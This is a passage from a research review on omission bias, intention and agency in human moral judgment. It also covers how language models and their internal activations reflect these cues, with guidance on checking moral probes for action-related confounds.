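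*Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis of 146 experiments with nearly 50,000 participants, estimates that describing a choice in positive or negative terms shifts moral judgments by 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after correction for publication bias. Even the smaller estimate is about half the omission effect. Changing "killed" to "did not save" changes the verb's affective valence as well as the action, and either change could affect the rating.

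### Action, intention and contact

*The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) used 18 pairs of scenarios, each designed to vary only action, intention or physical contact. The 332 online participants rated each choice on a seven-point scale from forbidden to obligatory.

In four of the scenarios, a runaway boxcar threatens five people, and a man stands on a footbridge over the track. Evan pulls a lever that drops the man in front of the boxcar to slow it. Jeff declines to pull a lever that would stop the man from falling, so that the man's body will slow the boxcar. Frank pushes the man with his hands. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar to a side track and, as a side effect, drops the man in front of it. Evan and Jeff differ in whether they act, Evan and Frank in whether they touch the man, and Evan and Dennis in whether the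 death is a means or a side effect. The researchers called this last difference the intention factor.

| Factor | What people judged worse | Average effect over six pairs | Smallest and largest effect | Adequate explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Harm by action rather than omission | 0.45 | 0.13 to 0.84 | 81% |
| Intention | Harm as a means rather than a side effect | 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.70 | 32% |
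| Contact | Harm by touch rather than without it | 0.32 | 0.07 to 0.62 | 60% |

All 18 differences ran in the expected direction, and 17 were statistically significant. The effect sizes divide the average difference by the spread of each person's differences, so they are not on the same scale as those of Jamison and colleagues. The range of effects in the table matters more than the averages. The largest action effect, in a scenario set at a pond, was over six times the smallest, so a study that used only one or two scenarios could have concluded that action hardly matters or that it matters a great deal.

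For the last column, participants explained why they had rated two scenarios differently. An explanation counted as adequate if it named a factual difference that could account for the ratings. People could usually give an adequate explanation for action but seldom for intention, and some denied any moral difference between the two cases they had just rated differently. Asking annotators to ignore a cue may therefore work better for action than for the difference between a means and a side effect, since many people don't know they use that difference.

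"Action" is itself a bundle. Spranca and colleagues tried to unpack it by asking 27 participants about cases that differed in smaller ways:

- Movement: a cashier puts $100 too much on the counter and you pick it up, or credits it to your account and you say nothing. Twelve people thought picking up the money was worse.
- Presence: a soldier misses an unwelcome order either because he is standing in the way of the antenna, or because it points the wrong way and he leaves it. Fourteen thought it was worse when the message would have got through in his absence.
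- Another cause: a man removes a rock that is holding back a neighbour's car with faulty brakes, or pushes a car himself. Nine thought pushing was worse.

Nobody gave the opposite judgment in any of these comparisons. A follow-up, which analysed 20 people, confirmed only the effect of presence when the cases differed in a single factor. The movement comparison was partly confounded, because some participants thought the shop would find an error in an account more easily than missing cash. Bennett's criterion, the number of ways in which the agent could have brought the harm about, had almost no effect in the follow-up, so it doesn't seem to be what people respond to when they condemn actions.

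### Why harmful acts seem worse

Spranca's participants often explained their judgments by saying that John causes Ivan's stomach ache if he recommends the dressing, but not if he says nothing. Of the 26 people who showed the bias in the tennis story and gave clear answers about causation, 22 said that John played a greater causal role when he spoke and that this was why they judged him more harshly. But people do not always report their own reasons accurately, and the participants may have judged John first and looked for a justification afterwards.

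Cushman and Young (2011), in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, avoided that difficulty by removing the moral stakes. In one moral scenario, Ed is rushing five dying people to hospital, and a cord hanging from his car knocks a climber off a cliff. In the matching omission, Jack could slow down so that a falling climber could grab the cord, but he drives on. The nonmoral versions replace the climber with a rock and the hospital with a theatre. Twenty people rated the moral scenarios and another twenty rated the nonmoral ones. The second group saw no moral difference between knocking a rock off a cliff and letting it fall, but they rated the action 2.0 points more causal and 0.7 points more intended on a seven-point scale. Actions therefore carry cues of causation and intention even when nobody does anything wrong.

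In a second experiment with 500 online participants, Cushman and Young tested whether perceived causation contributes to moral judgment by including agents who tried to hurt a bystander and failed. If people condemn actions more than omissions because actions seem to cause more harm, that gap should disappear when no harm occurs. It did disappear for failed attempts, where actions scored 0.29 points below omissions for wrongness. Successful actions scored 0.17 points above successful omissions, and accidental actions scored 0.32 points above accidental omissions. This pattern fits the causal explanation, but the gap for successful harms was already so small that removing the harm could not reduce it much.

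People rely more on causation when they decide how much punishment someone deserves than when they judge how wrong the conduct was. Accordingly, in a third experiment, the gap between action and omission was larger for punishment (1.34 points) than for wrongness (0.97). Cushman and Young acknowledge that participants might simply have been following the law, which punishes harmful actions more readily than harmful omissions. Under either explanation, the wording of a probe's label question changes the size of the action cue.

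Another explanation is that acting is evidence of intention. Someone who recommends the dressing probably wants Ivan to eat it, while someone who keeps quiet may just be slow to react. Jamison and colleagues found that participants who read only one ending attributed more intention to the agent who acted, by 0.28 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.58 in the witness story. (They also report a smaller difference in "causality", but they asked whether the agent understood the effect of his or her behaviour, which is about knowledge.) Inferred intention can't be the whole explanation, because a third of Spranca's participants still condemned the action more after agreeing that the intentions were equal. In the train story, switching the train also didn't improve people's view of the good choice as much as it worsened their view of the bad one. If switching merely signalled a stronger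 intention, the two effects should have been about equal.

Willemsen and Reuter (2016), in *Is there really an omission effect?*, attribute the effect to differences in the norms that agents violate. Ellen's lie violates a firm norm against lying to the police, while her silence violates at most a weaker expectation that witnesses come forward. One of Spranca's participants remarked that keeping quiet "seems to be the norm". When Willemsen and Reuter made actions and omissions violate equivalent norms, the omission effect disappeared, even for agents who foresaw and intended the bad outcome.

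This is a serious problem for many of the earlier scenarios. The rule against knocking climbers off cliffs is stricter than any rule about slowing down to rescue them, so Ed and Jack differ in more than action. But unequal rules can't explain why people think a driver who hits a rock causes its fall more than a driver who fails to stop it, since neither driver breaks a rule. They also don't easily explain the failed attempts, because somebody who knocks a barrel towards a bystander has broken the stricter rule whether or not the barrel hits. The causal cue probably exists independently of norms, but it may contribute less to moral verdicts than Cushman and Young's moral scenarios suggest.

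Norms also affect what counts as an omission. In experiments reported in Willemsen's *Omissions and expectations*, speakers of languages such as German and Polish applied their everyday word for an omission to a friend who failed to turn up as expected, but not to the other people who stayed away. Texts usually make an omission noticeable by mentioning an expectation, so a probe that responds to omissions might be detecting the expectation.

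Actions may seem more causal than omissions because actions transmit force and omissions do not. Henne, Niemi and colleagues (2019), in *A counterfactual explanation for the action effect in causal judgment*, propose instead that people find it easier to imagine an action not happening than to imagine an omission replaced by an action. When people imagine that Ed had not hit the rock, the rock stays where it is, so the collision looks like the cause. They are less likely to imagine that the driver who failed to stop a falling rock had stopped it.

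Both accounts predict the ordinary effect, so the researchers looked for a situation where the accounts' predictions differ. Their stories have no moral content. In one, Ned's boat will start only if its motor is in the lock position. Ned checks the motor and either moves it into that position or finds it there and leaves it. He then turns the key and the boat starts. Across three such stories and 806 participants, agreement that the outcome happened because of what the character did averaged 6.25 out of 7, and agreement that it happened because of what the character left alone averaged 5.75.

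In the next experiment, either of two conditions was enough to start the boat, and both held. The counterfactual account predicts that actions will now seem less causal than omissions, because imagining the action away makes it look less important when the boat would have started anyway. The force account predicts no reversal, because the action transmits as much force as before. Another 806 participants judged actions less causal than omissions, as the counterfactual account predicts. *Marbles in inaction* (Stephan, Willemsen and Gerstenberg, 2017) similarly found that people treat an omission as a cause to the extent that the outcome would have been different if the person had acted.

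A probe builder can separate action from perceived causation by varying the number of sufficient causes. People tend to judge an action as more causal than an omission when there is a single sufficient cause, but less causal when there is a second sufficient cause in the background. A probe whose score follows action in both situations is measuring something other than perceived causation.

### When moral judgment changes perceived agency

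Moral judgments also influence how people judge action, causation and intention. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) described a company chairman who starts a new programme for profit, knowing that it will affect the environment and not caring whether it does. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of participants said that he had harmed it intentionally, but when the programme helped the environment, only 23% said that he had helped it intentionally. The chairman's knowledge, motive and indifference were the same in both versions.

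In *Culpable causation*, Alicke (1992) found a similar effect for causation. As Cushman and Young recount the experiment, a driver speeds home on a slick road and crashes. People judged him more responsible for causing the crash if he was hurrying to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present, even though what he meant to hide had nothing to do with how the cars collided.

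Cushman and Young's scenarios about rocks and climbers suggest how far such effects can spread. The table gives the average difference between the two members of each pair, in points on a seven-point scale. A positive number means people saw more causation or intention in the first.

| Comparison | Causation, nonmoral | Causation, moral | Intention, nonmoral | Intention, moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
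| Action against omission | 1.99 | 1.93 | 0.69 | 1.40 |
| Means against side effect | −0.05 | 0.56 | 1.15 | 0.67 |
| Contact against no contact | 0.15 | 0.54 | −0.05 | 0.70 |

Physical contact is the clearest case. Touching a person raised ratings of both causation and intention, while touching a rock made no reliable difference to either, even though the stories had the same causal structure. Cushman and Young infer that people first disapproved of the contact and then saw more causation and intention in it. Another possible explanation is that the moral stories also replaced objects with people in mortal danger, and danger alone might make readers attend more closely to what the agent did. The difference in causation ratings between actions and omissions was as large without moral content as with it, so it does not depend on a moral verdict. About half of the difference in intention ratings,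 however, appeared only in the moral stories.

These findings spoil an obvious remedy for a confounded contrast set: asking people to rate the agency in each text and then removing whatever the ratings predict. The ratings may contain moral judgment already. A small calculation shows the damage. Let A be the agency that a text describes and B its badness. Suppose the two are uncorrelated across the texts and each has a variance of 1. Suppose also that badness leaks into raters' impressions of agency, so that their rating is

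R = A + 0.5B

The best linear prediction of B from R has a slope of 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. Subtracting that prediction from B leaves

B − 0.4(A + 0.5B) = 0.8B − 0.4A

A fifth of the moral signal is gone, and what remains falls as described agency rises, although the two were unrelated at the start. This happens because badness raises the agency rating, so a bad text with the same rating as a good one must describe less agency. The leak of 0.5 is illustrative, but any positive leak has both effects.

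Psychologists often test whether one factor explains another's effect by controlling for ratings of the first. Cushman and Young rejected this method because moral judgments partly determine ratings of cause and intention, so they changed the stories instead. A probe builder can likewise control what the text states, such as whether the agent moved, what the agent knew and what the agent was trying to do. Ratings of nonmoral counterparts, such as the falling rock, are safer to use because there is no wrongdoing to influence them. If the target is blame, removing inferred intention would be a mistake even if the ratings were perfect.

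### Precedents from brain imaging

Neuroscientists have faced the same problem. Schaich Borg, Hynes and colleagues (2006), in *Consequences, Action, and Intention as Factors in Moral Judgments*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity, while people considered moral scenarios and similar nonmoral ones. The scenarios varied the amount of harm, the choice between action and inaction, and whether harm was a means or a side effect. When the options differed only in the amount of harm, the moral and nonmoral scenarios activated similar brain areas. When limiting the harm required a harmful action, the moral scenarios produced more activity in areas associated with emotion. A contrast between harmful actions and harmless omissions would have mixed these effects.

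Koster-Hale, Saxe and colleagues (2013), in *Decoding moral judgments from neural representations of intentions*, used a method closer to probing. They examined the pattern of activity across many small volumes of brain tissue, much as a probe reads many numbers in an activation. In the right temporoparietal junction, a region people use to think about other minds, intentional and accidental harms produced distinct patterns. The more distinct a person's patterns were, the more differently that person judged the two kinds of harm morally. In autistic adults, the researchers found no such difference between the patterns.

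The link to moral judgment makes the finding harder to interpret. Intentional harms are usually worse than accidental ones, so that contrast alone can't show whether the patterns carry information about intention, wrongness or both. Stories about intended and accidental events that harm nobody would help to separate them. A signal for intention should still differ between knocking over a stack of tins on purpose and bumping into it by accident, while a signal for wrongness should differ little.

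## How language models treat action, agency and intention

People tend to judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions. Language models could pick up this habit in pretraining, when they learn to predict the next word of text that people wrote, or in finetuning, when developers turn them into chatbots by training them further on example conversations and people's ratings of answers. Experiments on models' answers point mostly to finetuning.

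### Omission bias in models' answers

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to several language models. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the good of a group, and others set costs and benefits against a moral rule. In the second kind, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more strongly than people. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, adds that this held whether or not acting broke a moral rule, so a preference for following rules can't explain it.

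The effect is clearest in questions about helping others. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The four models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it did not. Not acting often meant carrying on as before, so the questions mix omission with the status quo, as the early vaccine studies did.

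A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. 404 Media reports that in everyday dilemmas taken from Reddit, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the models. This bias can be mistaken for omission bias, because "no" is the natural way to decline to act.

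Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The pretrained version and Centaur, which was finetuned on data from psychology experiments, showed neither bias. The version finetuned as a chatbot showed both. Researchers who build probes therefore can't assume that an action cue has the same influence in a chatbot as in the pretrained model it was built from.

### Mirror frames and the injured deer

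Many moral dilemmas tie inaction to one outcome. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, give the example of a gang that has taken hostages, where the options are to kill the gang's leader or to refuse. Refusing follows the rule against killing, but it is also the inaction option. They tested 22 models on dilemmas from the same collection, and 19 leaned towards following the rule. Answers like these can't show whether a model favours the rule or the inaction.

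In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) deal with this by asking about each dilemma twice. Their benchmark, OMIT, consists of pairs of versions of the same situation, called mirror frames. Both versions have the same two possible outcomes, but doing nothing leads to one outcome in the first version and the other outcome in the second.

In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road. A friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In the action frame, the friend waits for instructions, and the question is "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" In the omission frame, the friend is about to go ahead, and the question is whether the driver will stop him. Someone who thinks the deer should die answers yes to the first question and no to the second.

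| Action frame | Omission frame | What happens to the deer | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Dies quickly both times | Consistent |
| No | Yes | Goes on suffering both times | Consistent |
| No | No | Suffers in the first, dies in the second | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Dies in the first, suffers in the second | Action bias |

The omission bias rate is the share of scenarios in which a model declines to act both times:

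OBR = (1/n) Σ 1[(a_act, a_om) = (no, no)]

Here a_act and a_om are the answers in the two frames, the bracket equals 1 when both are "no" and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of scenarios with usable answers in both frames. The action bias rate is calculated the same way for pairs of "yes" answers, and the consistent rate for pairs with one "yes" and one "no", so the three rates add up to one.

The researchers started with 680 ambiguous dilemmas and had GPT-5 rewrite them as mirror frames, which left 657 usable pairs. GPT-4.1-mini then answered each pair in the roles of five moral philosophers, including a utilitarian, a Kantian and a care ethicist. The researchers kept the 218 scenarios in which at least two philosophers consistently favoured opposite outcomes.

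| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.550 | 0.009 | 0.440 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.491 | 0.050 | 0.459 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.450 | 0.023 | 0.528 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.298 | 0.046 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.274 | 0.084 | 0.642 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.165 | 0.014 | 0.821 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.110 | 0.046 | 0.844 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.063 | 0.227 | 0.710 |

In each of the three model families with two sizes, the larger model had less omission bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, partly because it often intervened in both frames, and it was less consistent than Llama-3.1-70B. Five further models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, had rates between 0.060 and 0.252. The way the scenarios were selected raises all these rates. The eight models in the table averaged 0.30 on the 218 selected scenarios, compared with about 0.17 on a random sample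 from all 657.

### What the omission bias rate leaves open

In OMIT, declining to act always means answering "no", so the omission bias rate also reflects any preference for the word "no". A program that answered "no" at random three times out of four would have an omission bias rate of 0.56, slightly above Gemma-3-12B's, although it would also answer "yes" twice in 6% of scenarios, which Gemma hardly ever did. Asking "Will you let your friend go ahead?" in the omission frame would make "yes" the inactive answer and help to separate omission bias from a preference for "no". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) finds that such yes-or-no answers also depend on which option comes first.

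The word "bias" can mislead here, because someone who believes that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it could consistently refuse to order a killing and also decline to prevent one. Lee and colleagues accept that their rate doesn't show that either action or inaction is morally better. The rate measures how far an answer depends on who would have to intervene, which is what a probe builder needs to know about an action cue.

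That dependence also changes with the prompt. Telling the eight models to think step by step lowered the average omission bias rate from 0.300 to 0.140. About half of that drop came from models switching to consistent answers, and the other half from models switching to intervening both times. Asking the models to imagine the situation with the default reversed raised the rate to 0.567. Asking them to state a moral principle first lowered the average to 0.207 but raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate to 0.896.

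All of these tests measure what a model says somebody should do. Moral probes are usually applied to descriptions of what somebody has already done, and a model could tend to recommend inaction without representing completed actions as worse than omissions. Finding out whether it represents them as worse requires looking at its activations.

### Evaluation, potency and activity

In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words on scales between opposites, such as soft to hard or fast to slow. People's ratings on dozens of scales depended largely on three underlying dimensions, which Osgood's group called evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Most people would probably rate "hurricane" as bad, strong and active, and "lullaby" as good, weak and passive. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*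 (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) recounts that the same three dimensions emerged in many countries.

Researchers usually find such dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. The method makes its components uncorrelated, so finding separate components for evaluation and activity doesn't mean that the two are separate in everyday concepts. A scale such as kind to cruel can reflect both. People also tend to rate soft things as kind, although softness is not a moral property.

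Kozlowski and colleagues looked for this structure in embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. They found that three components preserved 40% to 55% of the variation in the positions of 301 words on 28 scales. But moral probes usually read later layers, where the activation also reflects the surrounding text.

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, therefore moved the analysis to activations from layers a third to halfway through Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B. They had ratings of 360 words on 32 scales from 1,750 Americans. To get a word's activation, they placed the word in four short prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaged the activations over all tokens and prompts.

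They built an axis for each scale from ten pairs of opposites. For evaluation, the pairs included good and bad, and great and terrible. If p_j is the activation for the positive word in pair j and n_j the activation for the negative word, the axis is

axis = (1/10) Σ (p_j − n_j)

This is a difference of means, the same calculation that produces a simple moral probe, but applied to single words instead of sentences. A word's position along an axis correlated with people's ratings of it on every scale, with correlations ranging from just over 0.3 to over 0.8.

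The axes also overlapped. The first three components accounted for more than 45% of the variance among the 32 axes in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one, compared with about 9% if all the axes had been perpendicular. In an analysis of the 360 words' positions along the axes, the first three components accounted for over 70% of the variance. Scales on which people gave similar ratings also tended to have axes pointing in similar directions.

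The three components only partly match Osgood's. Kozlowski and Boutyline found that the space they span closely resembles the one from the human ratings, but that only the first component, which runs from positive to negative in both, lines up closely by itself. The second and third are less well aligned, so a probe builder shouldn't assume that a model's third component measures activity.

Osgood's activity dimension measures how lively a thing seems, not whether someone acts or omits to act. A jogger who runs past a drowning child is active in this sense, but failing to help is still an omission.

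### How one direction spills over into another

Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions, is a common measure of their overlap. It is 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. It also determines how far moving a representation along one direction moves it along the other.

Kozlowski and Boutyline tested whether such overlaps affect what a model answers. They asked the models, for example, whether "piano" was more soft or more hard, and while a model processed the question they steered the word along a different axis, such as ugly to beautiful. If w is the word's activation, with length ‖w‖, and f is a step of length 1 along the steering axis, the new activation is

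w′ = w + 0.33‖w‖f

Let g be the unit vector along the soft axis. The word's position along g changes by 0.33‖w‖ times the cosine similarity of f and g. If the similarity is 0.3, pushing "piano" towards beautiful also pushes it towards soft by about a tenth of the activation's length.

The geometry also predicted how steering changed the model's answers. The more closely two axes aligned, the more steering along one changed the answers on the other, in the predicted direction. The researchers altered only the tokens of the word itself, so the effect had to pass through the rest of the model to reach the answer. Spillovers were much smaller in the 70B model, but so was the effect of steering on the intended scale, which suggests that the larger model responds less to steering in general, not that its axes are further apart.

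Balancing the contrast set does not solve the problem of overlap. In the earlier worked example, equal shares of actions in the good and bad texts would have removed the cue only because moral value and action lay in perpendicular directions. Suppose instead that the directions for badness and action have a cosine similarity of c, while good and bad texts are still 2 units apart and an action still adds 4 units.

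With balanced texts, the difference of means points exactly along badness. But an action now adds 4c to the badness score. At c = 0.3 that is 1.2, more than half the distance between good and bad. Once c exceeds 0.5, good actions get higher badness scores than bad omissions, and the probe's accuracy on the balanced set falls to 50%. Logistic regression can avoid this by learning a direction tilted away from the action direction, but that also tilts it away from the badness direction, as Marks and Tegmark observed for truth. Kozlowski and Boutyline studied single words, so their results don't show how large c is for sentences about conduct.

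One way to try to separate the directions before fitting a probe is whitening, which rescales the space so that directions that used to vary together no longer do. Earlier work had shown that whitening reduces unintended effects of steering, but when Kozlowski and colleagues tested it, the average correlation between the words' positions and people's ratings fell by about 20%. They suggest that overlaps carry part of a concept's meaning. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions, so a lack of space doesn't explain why good, kind and soft lie close together.

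### Who did what to whom

Descriptions of conduct also indicate who acted and who was acted on. Linguists call these thematic roles. The agent does something, and the patient undergoes it. "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author was saved by the lawyer" have the same agent, although the order of the nouns is reversed. "The author saved the lawyer" has the same grammatical structure as the first sentence, but the roles are swapped.

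In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared how four models represent such sentences. They used versions of BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon trained only to predict words. For each of 94 sentences, the researchers measured how similar the model's activation was to its activations for variants of that sentence. They read the activations at the final full stop in GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, and at a special summary token in BERT.

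In all four models, a sentence was more similar to the version with the roles swapped than to the passive version with the same meaning. About 120 people rated the same kinds of pairs and found the passive version more similar. Wording may explain part of the models' pattern, since swapping the roles only rearranges the words, while the passive adds "was" and "by".

Even if roles have little effect on the activation as a whole, a few of its values might still encode them. A second experiment tested this with 1,200 sentences about one person giving something to another. Each of 50 sets used 12 grammatical structures, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man", and then the same 12 with the people swapped. The researchers trained a linear classifier to predict, from the difference between two sentences' activations, whether both sentences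 gave the people the same roles. They trained it on ten of the structures and tested it on the other two, so it couldn't succeed by learning features specific to one structure. They found little evidence of role information in any part of the activations.

Attention heads, the components that determine how much the activation at one word draws on the activations at other words, gave a different result. The researchers analysed heads only in BERT, where every word can draw on every other, and some of them distinguished matching from reversed roles regardless of the grammar. So at least one model computes who did what to whom, but that information is only weakly present in the activation that a probe would normally read.

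The negative result has limits. Deciding whether two sentences match is harder than identifying the agent in one of them, so a probe trained on single sentences might find more role information. Earlier studies did find such information in activations, but mostly in ordinary text, where the words alone often make it obvious who would be doing what. The four models are also small by current standards, and none had been finetuned as a chatbot.

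Still, the finding is a reason to be cautious about any direction that supposedly measures agency in a sentence. Such a direction could be responding to the active voice, or to sentences that begin with a person. To rule that out, a test set needs passive sentences with clear agents and active sentences whose subject merely undergoes something, such as "Marta received a parcel".

Whether a moral probe needs to track who did what to whom depends on its target. "The nurse cheated the patient" and "The patient cheated the nurse" describe about equally bad events, so a probe for outcomes can ignore the roles, but a probe for blame has to connect the cheating to the right person. In most current models an activation can't reflect later words, so the activation at a person's name can't show whether that person cheated if the name comes before the verb. A better place to read the activation is in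 a second sentence, where the person is named again.

Thematic role is also only one part of agency. Dele is the agent in "Dele woke the baby", even if he did it by accident when he coughed. Researchers have built separate probes for intention, foreknowledge and control, which reveal more about how a model represents somebody's part in an event.

### The Knobe effect before and after finetuning

People call a side effect intentional more readily when it is harmful than when it is helpful, as in Knobe's story about the chairman and the environment. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tested for this Knobe effect with 80 scenarios, half with harmful side effects and half with helpful ones. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The models rated from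 0 to 10 how intentionally Bill caused the deaths. Each model answered each scenario 283 times, with some randomness in the sampling.

The table shows the difference between the average ratings for harmful and helpful side effects. The figures for people come from an earlier study, in which 22 participants rated 20 of the scenarios.

| | Gap after pretraining | Harmful, after finetuning | Helpful, after finetuning | Gap after finetuning |
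|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |
| People | – | 7.62 (no finetuning) | 4.47 (no finetuning) | 3.15 |

Two smaller models followed the same pattern, with gaps close to zero after pretraining and of 1.70 and 3.08 after finetuning. This agrees with what Cheung and colleagues found for omission bias. But pretrained models are worse at following instructions. Their average ratings all lay between about 3.5 and 5.6, whatever the side effect, and a model that continued the text with an almost arbitrary number would also show no gap. A pretrained model might therefore link harm with intention internally even if the link doesn't appear in its ratings.

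Because of the gap in finetuned models, controlling for a model's own ratings of intention when building a probe is as risky as controlling for people's ratings, and for the same reason.

Raimondi and colleagues also looked for the effect in activations. At each layer, they averaged the final activation separately over the 40 harmful and 40 helpful scenarios, then measured the size of the difference between the two averages. In the finetuned models, the differences were concentrated in the middle and later layers, while the pretrained models showed little difference at any layer. The researchers conclude that those middle and later layers encode the bias. But because the comparison is between harmful and helpful texts, the difference could also reflect the harm in the stories, the intention the model attributes to Bill, or the higher number the model is about to print. Comparing harmful and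 helpful scenarios that the model rates as equally intentional would help separate these explanations.

The researchers then used patching, which replaces activations in one run of a model with activations from another run. They ran the same scenario through the pretrained and finetuned versions of each model, copied the pretrained activations at a single layer into the finetuned version, and let that run finish. Patching the most effective layer reduced the gap from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma-2-9B.

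The patch replaces much more than one layer's work, so this result does not show that the bias is stored in one layer. The activation at layer 15 contains the results of all the layers up to that point, so the patched Mistral is in effect a pretrained model for its first 15 layers and a finetuned one after that. Its scores on standard tests support this reading, because the patch reversed most of finetuning's effect on them along with the Knobe effect. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Mistral scored 59.5% after pretraining, 53.4% after finetuning and 59.3% with the patch. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the corresponding scores were 42.6%, 55.9% and 46.1%.

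## Checking existing moral probes for action and agency cues

A published moral probe usually comes with its contrast texts, or at least with examples of them. Anyone who wants to reuse the probe can therefore look for cues that separate the good texts from the bad ones. The check has four steps, and the first three need no access to the model:

1. Read every text in both groups, together with the prompt around it.
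2. Annotate each text for the cues: whether the person acts or omits to act, whether the grammatical subject is the agent, whether the text states an intention, whether the conduct causes the outcome and how much movement it involves. Add any other difference that the reading turned up.
3. Fit a classifier that predicts the moral label from these annotations alone, and measure its accuracy on held-out texts.
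4. Compare that accuracy with the probe's accuracy on the same held-out texts.

The accuracy from step 3 is the cue-only baseline. In the first worked example, 90% of the bad texts and 30% of the good ones described actions, so labeling every action bad and everything else good is right 80% of the time. The mixed probe also scored 80%, so it did no better than the cue alone.

A high baseline indicates a problem with the texts, but not necessarily with the probe. If every bad text described an action and every good text an omission, the baseline would be 100%, but a perfect detector of moral value would also score 100%. A probe that beats the baseline may still be responding to a cue that the annotators missed.

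One can also test whether actions get higher badness scores than omissions among the bad texts alone, and whether bad texts still outscore good ones among the actions alone. In the worked example, these differences are 9.6 and 4 points, which shows that the score mixes action with badness. The first difference may arise simply because the actions describe worse conduct than the omissions. Matching actions and omissions on human ratings of badness helps, although those ratings can themselves contain omission bias.

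Small contrast sets also make the comparison in step 4 imprecise. Suppose that, on 96 texts, a probe gets 12 right that the baseline gets wrong, and the baseline gets 4 right that the probe gets wrong. The probe's accuracy is more than 8 percentage points higher, but if the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time.

### Tools for annotation

Linguists have built two resources that can speed up step 2. In *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films*, Sap, Prasettio and colleagues (2017) collected people's judgments of what verbs imply about their subjects. A verb conveys high agency if its subject seems decisive and in control, and low agency if the subject seems passive. For example, someone who searches for a way out has more agency than someone who waits. The power frame records whether the verb gives its subject authority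 over its object, or the object authority over the subject.

A verb lexicon is quick to apply but ignores context. For example, a man who waits for his cousin to drown is carrying out a choice, even though "wait" suggests low agency. A lexicon would also treat "stopped the boulder" and "could have stopped the boulder" alike unless the annotator handled the difference separately.

Semantic proto-role labels are slower but better suited to the purpose. The linguist David Dowty proposed that "agent" is a cluster of properties, such as acting on purpose, being aware, causing a change and moving, rather than a single category. *Semantic Proto-Roles* (Reisinger, Rudinger and colleagues, 2015) turned such properties into plain questions and asked annotators how likely each was to hold of each participant in a sentence. Annotators therefore rate intention, causation and movement separately, and the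 cue-only classifier can use each rating as its own input. Neither resource has a label for omissions, so the annotator has to add one.

Moral judgment affects how people rate intention, so it is safer to ask what a text states ("Does it say what she was trying to do?") than to ask for an impression ("How intentional was this?").

Agreement between annotators also needs a correction for chance, because omissions are rare in most contrast sets. If two people each label 95% of texts as actions, entirely at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

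κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The annotators agreed on 94% of items, but kappa is only 0.37, so they would need a clearer definition of an omission before anyone relied on their labels.

### An early moral direction

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2022), in *Large pre-trained language models contain human-like biases of what is right and wrong to do*, looked for a moral direction in the language model BERT. They put short descriptions of actions into questions about whether one should do them, and took the direction along which BERT's representations of these questions varied most. Positions along this direction matched people's moral ratings fairly well.

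This showed that the main difference among those questions was related to approval. But a list of things to do and not to do contains hardly any omissions, so it could not show where a failure to help would fall along the direction. Later studies have used larger models and better controls, but their texts also contain hardly any omissions.

### The sentences behind *Value Entanglement*

Cho and colleagues computed their moral direction at each layer as the difference between the mean last-token activations for their 48 good and 48 bad sentences, then scaled it to length 1.

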